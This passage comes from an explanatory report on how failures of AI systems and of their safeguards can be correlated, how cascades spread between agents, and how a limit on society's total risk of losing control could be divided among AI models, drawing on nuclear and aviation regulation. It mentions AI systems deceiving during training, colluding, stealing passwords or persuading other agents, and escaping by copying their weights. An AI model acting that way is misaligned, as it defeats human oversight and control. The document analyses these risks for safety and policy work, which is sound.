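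Using different models as layers does not guarantee that the layers will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than independence would predict. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

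*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience with the Large Hadron Collider, recommends that protective systems measure different physical quantities or use different technologies and power sources. Combining a transcript monitor with a limit on network access follows the same principle, though the two could fail together if the same administrator misconfigured both.

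### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Developers also rely on several techniques to train models to behave as intended. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

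Dung and Mai examine seven techniques and judge whether each is vulnerable to seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost of safety, such as lower performance.
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
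- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models carry the wrong lessons from their safety training into new situations.

The next table uses their ratings to compare some pairs of techniques. Human feedback and AI feedback train a model on ratings of its answers. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a design for a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals.

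| Pair of techniques | Conditions to which both are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Human feedback and AI feedback | Five: capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, work that is hard to judge, wrong lessons |
| Human feedback and representation engineering | Two: early deception, wrong lessons |
| Debate and representation engineering | One: wrong lessons |
| Scientist AI and representation engineering | None clearly |

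The cheapest techniques share the most weaknesses because they all fit into the usual training process. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is very risky. They are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, though nobody knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two are compatible.

The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because companies might not build Scientist AI. Its main weakness is that it would probably be less capable than ordinary models, and if nobody uses it, it can't protect against the failure of another technique.

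A technique that often fails can still be worth adding if it fails for different reasons. Suppose two existing techniques each fail 10% of the time and always fail together. Adding a third technique with the same weakness would leave the chance that all of them fail at 10%. Adding one that failed 30% of the time, but independently of the other two, would reduce it to 3%. Dung and Mai therefore want researchers to prioritize techniques with unusual weaknesses.

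The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments, and they call the analysis exploratory. It is also inconsistent in places. For example, their table lists no vulnerability to deception or collusion for iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, but the text says the method may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring and other safeguards applied after training, some of which may fail for different reasons.

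To turn a list of shared weaknesses into a probability, somebody has to estimate how likely each condition is and how often each technique would fail under it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model learns to deceive early in training, and that three techniques each fail 80% of the time if it does and 2.2% of the time if it doesn't, with failures independent in either case. Each technique then fails about 10% of the time overall, but all three fail together 5.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent overall.

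### When the estimates share an error

So far we have assumed that the probabilities are correct. But if every system is tested with the same flawed evaluation, all the estimates can be too low, even if the systems have nothing else in common.

Suppose a developer uses the same test on 20 unrelated systems and estimates a 1% risk for each. The test has a 90% chance of being accurate and a 10% chance of understating the risk tenfold, which would make each system's true risk 10%. In either case, the systems fail independently. Allowing for the possible error raises the chance of at least one failure from 18.2% to about 25%. The chance of at least five failures rises much more, from 1.4 in a million to about 0.4%.

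Common causes and shared estimation errors call for different remedies. Replacing half the systems with another company's would not help if the developer assessed the replacements with the same flawed test, but using a different kind of test might. If exactly two of the 20 systems failed, the chance that the test was flawed would rise from 10% to about 67%, and the developer should increase its estimates for the other 18. If a common cause were the problem instead, the developer would want to know whether those 18 had the same defect.

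The error can also make the estimates too high, for example if a test provokes failures that would rarely happen in ordinary use.

In *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, Iskandar (2026) points out that the inputs to a risk model may be related because they come from the same data or the same experts. Treating them as independent can give a misleadingly precise result, as happened with the fault tree for losing control by 2070. Iskandar instead calculates the highest and lowest results that any relationship between the inputs would allow. In a worked example, analyses that ignored or simplified these relationships produced narrower ranges of plausible outcomes.

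Evaluators from different model families can still share an error. Eslamimehr tested ten models from three companies and had their answers scored by models from other families, without telling the scorers which model had written each answer. All the scorers were language models, so they may have shared a preference for long or confident answers. No person checked the scores, and fewer than half of the 794 answers received a score.

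### Failures that cause other failures

Several systems can also fail because one failure leads to another, which engineers call a cascade. An AI agent might steal a password that lets it take over a second agent, or persuade other agents to join in. A cascade doesn't need a common cause, because the systems could have quite different weaknesses.

Cascades raise each system's probability of failure, whereas in the shared-flaw example it stayed at 1%. Suppose 20 systems each have an independent 1% chance of failing on their own, and any failure spreads to all the others. The chance that all 20 fail is then 18.2%, which is also each system's own risk, and the expected number of failures rises from 0.2 to about 3.6. A developer who tested each system in isolation would still find a risk of 1%. Even the upper limit of 4% for five or more failures would be wrong, because it is calculated from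 that 1%.

Most cascades would not spread that far. Their size depends on the branching ratio *R*, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If *R* is below one, a cascade dies out. In a large group, one initial failure leads to 1/(1 − *R*) failures on average, including itself. That is two failures when *R* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *R* is above one, a cascade can spread to a large part of the group, though some still die out early by chance.

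Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this threshold for AI agents. In their analysis, failures can spread through technical connections, such as a shared password, or through persuasion, where one agent talks another into a harmful action without exploiting any software weakness. Under certain conditions, the branching ratios for the two kinds of spread add. If each is 0.6, either kind would die out alone, but the combined ratio is 1.2, so someone who audited only the technical connections would wrongly conclude that large cascades were impossible. In the UK institute's tests, later agents reused one agent's accounts, which was a small example of such spread, but the tests were not designed to measure a branching ratio.

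Using different base models helps against a cascade only if it stops the failure from spreading. It can help when the failure depends on a weakness that other models may not share, but not when it depends on a stolen password, which works regardless of who built the agent. Cutting connections between systems is more direct, although it makes them less useful to each other. Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents built on unrelated models can still fail together if they copy each other more when conditions are bad, much as investors do in a panic.

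The branching ratio counts all failures equally, so it may be a misleading measure of the risk to society as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a small disruption to a critical service can matter more than a larger failure in an isolated system. A cascade through 100 customer-service agents could do much less harm than one that reached two agents managing an electricity grid.

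### What an estimate for society would need

A realistic estimate has to combine all these mechanisms. The table lists the main inputs.

| Input | What is known about it |
|---|---|
| The event, the period and the systems covered | The analyst can choose these, but many published figures omit at least one |
| How many systems are in use, and with what permissions | Developers know part of this for their own systems |
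| Each system's risk in real use | Test results exist but may not carry over |
| Which systems share models, training methods, data or evaluators | Partly known, since developers don't disclose every relationship |
| The chance of a dangerous shared flaw, and how many systems would fail because of it | Unmeasured |
| How often all the safeguards fail together | Partly measurable for known attacks, but unmeasured for a model that hides its intentions |
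| How many further failures each failure causes | Unmeasured |
| How many failures, and of what kind, people could recover from | Unmeasured |
| How far the estimates share an error | Unmeasured, though different methods can help to reveal it |

Researchers saw the need for this kind of estimate years ago. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) warned that one model used in several important fields could fail in all of them. They also quoted a 2021 paper from the US standards agency NIST, which called for "managing the aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects". But Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are still only illustrative, and they say the central problem they leave open is fitting their model to real data.

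These inputs are harder to measure for AI than for natural disasters. According to Leung and colleagues, insurers can handle the correlated losses from a hurricane because it starts outside the insured system and its damage depends on a measurable intensity, such as wind speed. A fault at an AI provider has no comparable measure. The closest precedents are attacks on widely used software, such as the 2020 SolarWinds compromise, but losses from these attacks have not reshaped the insurance market as those from major storms have.

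Recovery is especially difficult to estimate, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates it from the chance of a catastrophe:

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe).

Here *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent outcome after a catastrophe, including extinction and permanent disempowerment. The last term covers gradual loss of control, which might not involve a catastrophe. The equation is true by definition and doesn't assume independence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 4%, *Q* is 90%, and the chance of gradually losing control is 1%. The total is then (4% × 10%) + 1%, or 1.4%, most of which an analyst would miss by counting only catastrophes.

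*Q* can also fall when the world becomes safer. If better safeguards mostly prevent catastrophes that people would have recovered from, the chance of a catastrophe might fall from 4% to 1% and *Q* from 90% to 70%. The overall risk of a catastrophe with a permanent outcome would then fall from 0.4% to 0.3%, even though each remaining catastrophe would be more likely to have one. The paper gives no figures of its own for these quantities because they would require an explicit model and evidence that it does not have.

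A record of which systems share a base model is probably the easiest missing information to collect, because developers already know which models their products use. It could also change the result considerably. In the example with four base models, the chance of at least five failures was 3.9%. If the 20 systems instead used five base models, with four systems on each, at least five failures would require flaws in at least two base models. If those flaws were independent, the chance would be about 0.1%, although each system would still have a 1% risk.

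## How could a limit on society's risk be divided among AI systems?

A regulator can also work in the opposite direction, first deciding how much total risk society will accept and then calculating how much each AI system may contribute. Nuclear and aviation regulators have long used numerical benchmarks for part of this process, and their experience shows which parts would be hardest to apply to AI.

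### One accident in 10,000 reactor-years

Nuclear engineers measure safety by core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents that severely damage a reactor's core per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

If 400 reactors all just meet this benchmark and run for 25 years, they accumulate 10,000 reactor-years, and the expected number of core-damage accidents is one. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63%. With 800 reactors, the expected number would be two, even though every reactor would still meet the benchmark.

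In 1986 the NRC's commissioners set goals for public health, according to *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective* (Callan, 1997), a paper written for the commissioners. One goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. In 1990 the commissioners approved the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 for core damage as a subsidiary goal for preventing accidents. Core damage is easier to estimate than deaths because the consequences of a core melting vary so much.

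Plants never had to meet the 1 in 10,000 figure to get a licence. The commissioners originally intended the safety goals for judging regulations in general, not single plants. A later NRC paper records that in 2000 they declined to make preventing severe core damage a separate safety goal.

One of the 1986 goals does concern the risk to society as a whole. According to Callan, though, NRC staff in practice test it by calculating the risk to an individual. A limit on individual risk doesn't limit the total risk to society, because the danger a plant poses to the people who live beside it stays the same if the country builds another hundred elsewhere.

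Callan also points out that annual averages can hide short periods of much higher risk, such as when operators lower the coolant level during a shutdown. An annual average could also hide a dangerous week at an AI developer, such as one when its monitoring was switched off.

### Two pumps and six reactors

Reactors have backup equipment, so engineers need to know how often the backups fail together. A simple model uses the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backups.

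Suppose each of two backup pumps fails to start 1% of the time, and β is 10%. A common cause then disables both pumps 0.1% of the time, and each pump fails for its own reasons 0.9% of the time. If *Q* is each pump's overall failure rate,

P(both fail) ≈ β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]<sup>2</sup> = 0.001 + 0.009<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.108%.

This is about 11 times the 0.01% for independent pumps. A third identical pump would reduce it only to 0.100%, because the common cause would disable all three.

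Engineers can estimate β from maintenance records by counting how many past failures disabled more than one pump. Nobody has comparable records of dangerous failures in AI systems. The model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, which is reasonable for two pumps but often too pessimistic for many systems.

A common cause can also affect several reactors at once. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese site with six reactors, and three of the reactors melted down. Until then, most risk assessments had examined one reactor at a time.

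Suppose a site has six reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. If accidents are independent, the site can expect one about every 1,700 years, and the chance of three in the same year is about 1 in 50 billion. If the only possible cause is a flood that damages all six reactors, the site can expect an accident only once in 10,000 years, but one group of people will have to deal with all six at once. The figure per reactor is the same in both cases. The Fukushima accident therefore drew attention to risk per site-year, which covers everything that can go wrong at one site in a year.

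For AI, the equivalent of a site would be everything a single event can affect, such as all the products built on one base model or all the companies that use one testing supplier.

### One flight or the whole fleet

When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of a possible defect in an airliner, it calculates two kinds of risk. Individual risk is the chance of a fatal injury per flight hour. Fleet risk is the number of deaths or fatal accidents to expect over the fleet's remaining life if nobody corrects the defect. The draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives guideline values for both. For individual risk, the value is 1 in 10 million per flight hour. For fleet risk, it is three deaths, or 0.02 accidents if fewer than 150 people would be exposed in each. (The handbook weights accidents by the proportion of those people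 who would die.)

The risk to each passenger can be too high when the risk across the whole fleet is acceptable, and vice versa. Suppose ten old aircraft have 30,000 flight hours left between them, and a defect has a 1 in 2 million chance per hour of killing everyone on board. The expected number of crashes is only 0.015, but the passengers face five times the guideline risk. If a fleet instead has 432 million hours left and a risk of 1 in 100 million per hour, each passenger faces only a tenth of the guideline risk, but the expected number of crashes is more than four.

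The best-known use of the method was for the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018 a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed after a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down. The FAA issued a directive in response on 7 November, as FlightGlobal reports, and calculated the remaining risk on 3 December. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says the FAA estimated that a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, with over 2,900 deaths, unless Boeing fixed MCAS.

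Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the exact number of crashes as 15.4 but the lifetime as about 45 years. The longer lifetime doesn't affect the total, but it lengthens the average interval between crashes from about two years to about three. Both lifetimes could be right if one aircraft lasts 30 years and a fleet built over many years lasts 45. A Boeing presentation in the committee's hearing papers does use a retirement age of 30 years.

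Every 737 MAX had the same design flaw, but the sensors would have failed at different times, so the crashes would have come one by one. The flood at Fukushima, by contrast, caused several failures at once. A shared flaw in an AI model could produce either pattern, depending on whether something triggers it in all the copies at the same time.

The calculation also shows how much the choice of unit matters. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year (an invented figure) for 30 years, 15.4 crashes would be one per 28 million flight hours. That is about a third of the guideline for individual risk, so the MAX could have passed a test based only on the risk to each passenger. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* compares the 15.4 crashes with the fleet guideline of 0.02, which is 770 times smaller.

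The FAA still let the MAX fly, and it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. At the average rate in the FAA's forecast, 350 aircraft flying for seven months would together have had about a 2% chance of a fatal crash, so even a serious flaw can look tolerable over a short period. Regulators grounded the fleet only after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing everyone on board.

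The forecast may also have been far too low. The FAA had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly when MCAS activated. The House Transportation Committee considered this much too optimistic, because a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The expected number of crashes is proportional to the share of pilots who respond wrongly, so it would have been about 154 if that share were ten in 100.

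Boeing's internal guidelines, which the House Transportation Committee published with its hearing papers, combine the two kinds of risk in one rule. A condition is a safety issue if it makes the probability of a catastrophe higher than one in a billion, unless the chance of a catastrophe over the fleet's remaining life is below 10%. If the first probability is above one in 10 million, the condition is a safety issue however small the fleet is.

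### Dividing a limit among AI models

A regulator could adapt these methods to AI in four steps. All the numbers here are invented.

1. Choose a limit for society. Here it is a 1% chance of permanently losing control of AI within ten years.
2. Estimate how many systems will operate, and for how long. Ten developers with three advanced models each, in use for ten years, make 300 model-years.
3. Reserve part of the limit for common causes, here 0.4 percentage points.
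4. Divide the remaining 0.6 points by 300. Each model may then have a risk of 0.002% a year, or 1 in 50,000.

Because it relies on a simple sum, the fourth step doesn't require the models' failures to be independent.

The third step keeps a risk that all developers share from being counted once per developer. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance that all the developers' training has the same fatal flaw. If every developer had to include that 0.4% in its own figure, each would exceed its allowance, even though the catastrophe could happen only once. The third step moves the 0.4% out of the developers' figures and into the reserve, where it is counted once for the whole industry.

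Each model's allowance is about 0.002% a year. Clymer and colleagues' example threshold of 0.1% for a deployment is 50 times as large, and if every model had a 0.1% risk each year, the risks would add up to 30% a year. Showing from observation alone that a model met its allowance would take about 150,000 model-years without a loss of control, so developers would have to rely on safety cases.

Society's risk can also exceed the limit even if every developer keeps to its allowance. The next table shows what happens if the regulator has misjudged the number of developers or the common causes.

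| What turns out to be true | From separate models, at most | From common causes | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's estimates are right | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| There are 30 developers | 1.8% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Common causes pose a 3% risk | 0.6% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Both | 1.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

The number of developers is difficult to know because some work in other countries and some never release their models outside the company. Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it, so a single release can lead to many new systems. The regulator could recalculate the allowances every year, but a model that had passed might then fail because a rival had entered the market.

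If each model had its own allowance, a company could split one product into five models and get five allowances. An allowance per developer would prevent that, but it would give a company with one minor model the same share as one whose systems run much of the economy. Dividing the limit in proportion to the number of tasks may be less fair than it seems because, as the deployment calculations showed, the risk from a hostile model may hardly depend on how many tasks it does.

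An unmeasured common cause is a more serious problem. If it poses a 3% risk, society is over its limit even without the risks specific to each model, and improvements that affect only one developer's models can't bring the total below 3%. Also, no one company is responsible for a training method that the whole industry uses, whereas a power company is responsible for a whole site and an aircraft manufacturer for its design. The regulator would probably have to manage the reserve itself and pay for research into how large it should be.

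The length of the period in the first step also matters, because the risk accumulates if a government keeps renewing the limit. A limit of 1% per decade allows a risk of about 9.6% over a century, if the risk in each decade is independent.

### What present rules count

Current rules for advanced AI mostly concern individual models, incidents or companies. The table also includes three proposals in the US Congress that had not become law as of 4 December 2026, based on Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

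| Rule | Status | Main unit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in 2025 | One model | Each company sets its own for each systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | One incident, and one developer's models | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | One model | The government must approve an advanced model before its release |
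| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | One model | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | One model or developer | The government could block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Companies that sign the EU Code agree to estimate, in numbers or in words, the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, including loss of control. They also define levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and decide which levels they will accept. Two companies could therefore both comply while accepting very different probabilities of losing control.

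SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, without saying how probable that is. The harm must come from a single incident, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. A hundred incidents that each caused $900 million in damage would total $90 billion, but none would reach the law's damage threshold. Large developers must publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. From 2027, California will also publish combined information about serious incidents at different companies. This would help someone estimate the total risk across companies, but the law doesn't limit that total.

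Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 limits the total probability of losing control across all developers, and nothing in Transformer's account suggests that the federal proposals would. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities comes closest, because it could reduce the total risk without measuring it. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry don't set such a limit either.

Nuclear power and aviation also lack a limit on total risk. The NRC's benchmark doesn't restrict the number of reactors, and the FAA's fleet guideline applies to one defect at a time. If a fleet had 50 unrelated defects that each just met the guideline of 0.02, the expected number of fatal accidents would be one. These industries can manage without a total limit because society survives a meltdown or a plane crash and can tighten the rules afterwards. That may not be possible after a permanent loss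 of control, so the argument for a total limit is stronger for AI.

### Should regulators set a number at all?

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes one way of using numerical limits. Developers would model how their systems could cause harm and estimate the probabilities, independent experts would check the work, and a regulator would compare the results with limits set in advance. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limits to policymakers.

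A common limit would let outsiders compare companies, which undefined ratings such as "very low" do not. The MAX calculation allowed a similar comparison between aircraft. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents, according to Marco News. He could then ask why the FAA had not grounded the MAX, which had a forecast of 15.

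Calculating a risk also requires people to state their assumptions, which others can then criticise. The committee could criticise the figure of one pilot in 100 only because the FAA had needed such a figure for its calculation. But a number is of little use if the decision-makers don't see it. The FAA's head of aviation safety told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) calls it critical that senior officials see and understand such results.

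One objection to numerical limits is false precision. The National Academies found that the FAA's method doesn't adequately describe the uncertainty in its inputs. A former FAA engineer told The Columbian that the method standardises analysis but makes qualitative judgments look quantitative. If this is a problem in aviation, which has detailed records of accidents and equipment failures, it will be worse for AI.

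*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities because data are lacking. Bands reflect the uncertainty better, but they make a limit harder to apply. If each of the 300 model-years in the example had a risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the sum would be between 0.3% and 3%, so the regulator could not tell whether the industry was within its 0.6% share.

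AI systems also change in ways that pumps don't. Wisakanto and colleagues write that engineers can assess a power network by combining the failure rates of its parts, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. Further training may alter how the model makes decisions, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare assessing such a model to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Developers would therefore have to reassess their figures often.

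A regulator can also set fixed requirements that don't depend on any probability. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine fixed requirements with probabilistic ones. For example, an airliner has to be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept probabilities as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them.

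Touzet and colleagues want guarantees of this kind for the worst AI risks, but concede that current systems can't provide them. Engineers can't list all the accidents to design against, a model may find ways around a safety rule, and loss of control can't be tested directly. Simple requirements on a model's surroundings, such as keeping a system under test off the internet, are more practical, and an inspector can check them without estimating anything.

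Callan's argument for the core damage benchmark suggests another compromise, setting the limit on an earlier event that people can observe. For AI, this might be a model copying its weights to an outside server without permission. Suppose one such escape in 100 would lead to a permanent loss of control. Each model's allowance of 0.002% a year then becomes 0.2% a year for escapes, or 0.6 expected escapes over the 300 model-years. If there were three escapes, the regulator would have good reason to think that the industry was over the limit, because an industry at the limit would have only about a 2% chance of three or more.

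The one in 100 would still be a guess, and some ways of losing control don't involve an escape. Callan also warns that operators could neglect containment if they had a benchmark for preventing core damage but none for containing the radiation afterwards. A limit on escapes would likewise need a separate requirement that developers be able to find and shut down an escaped model.
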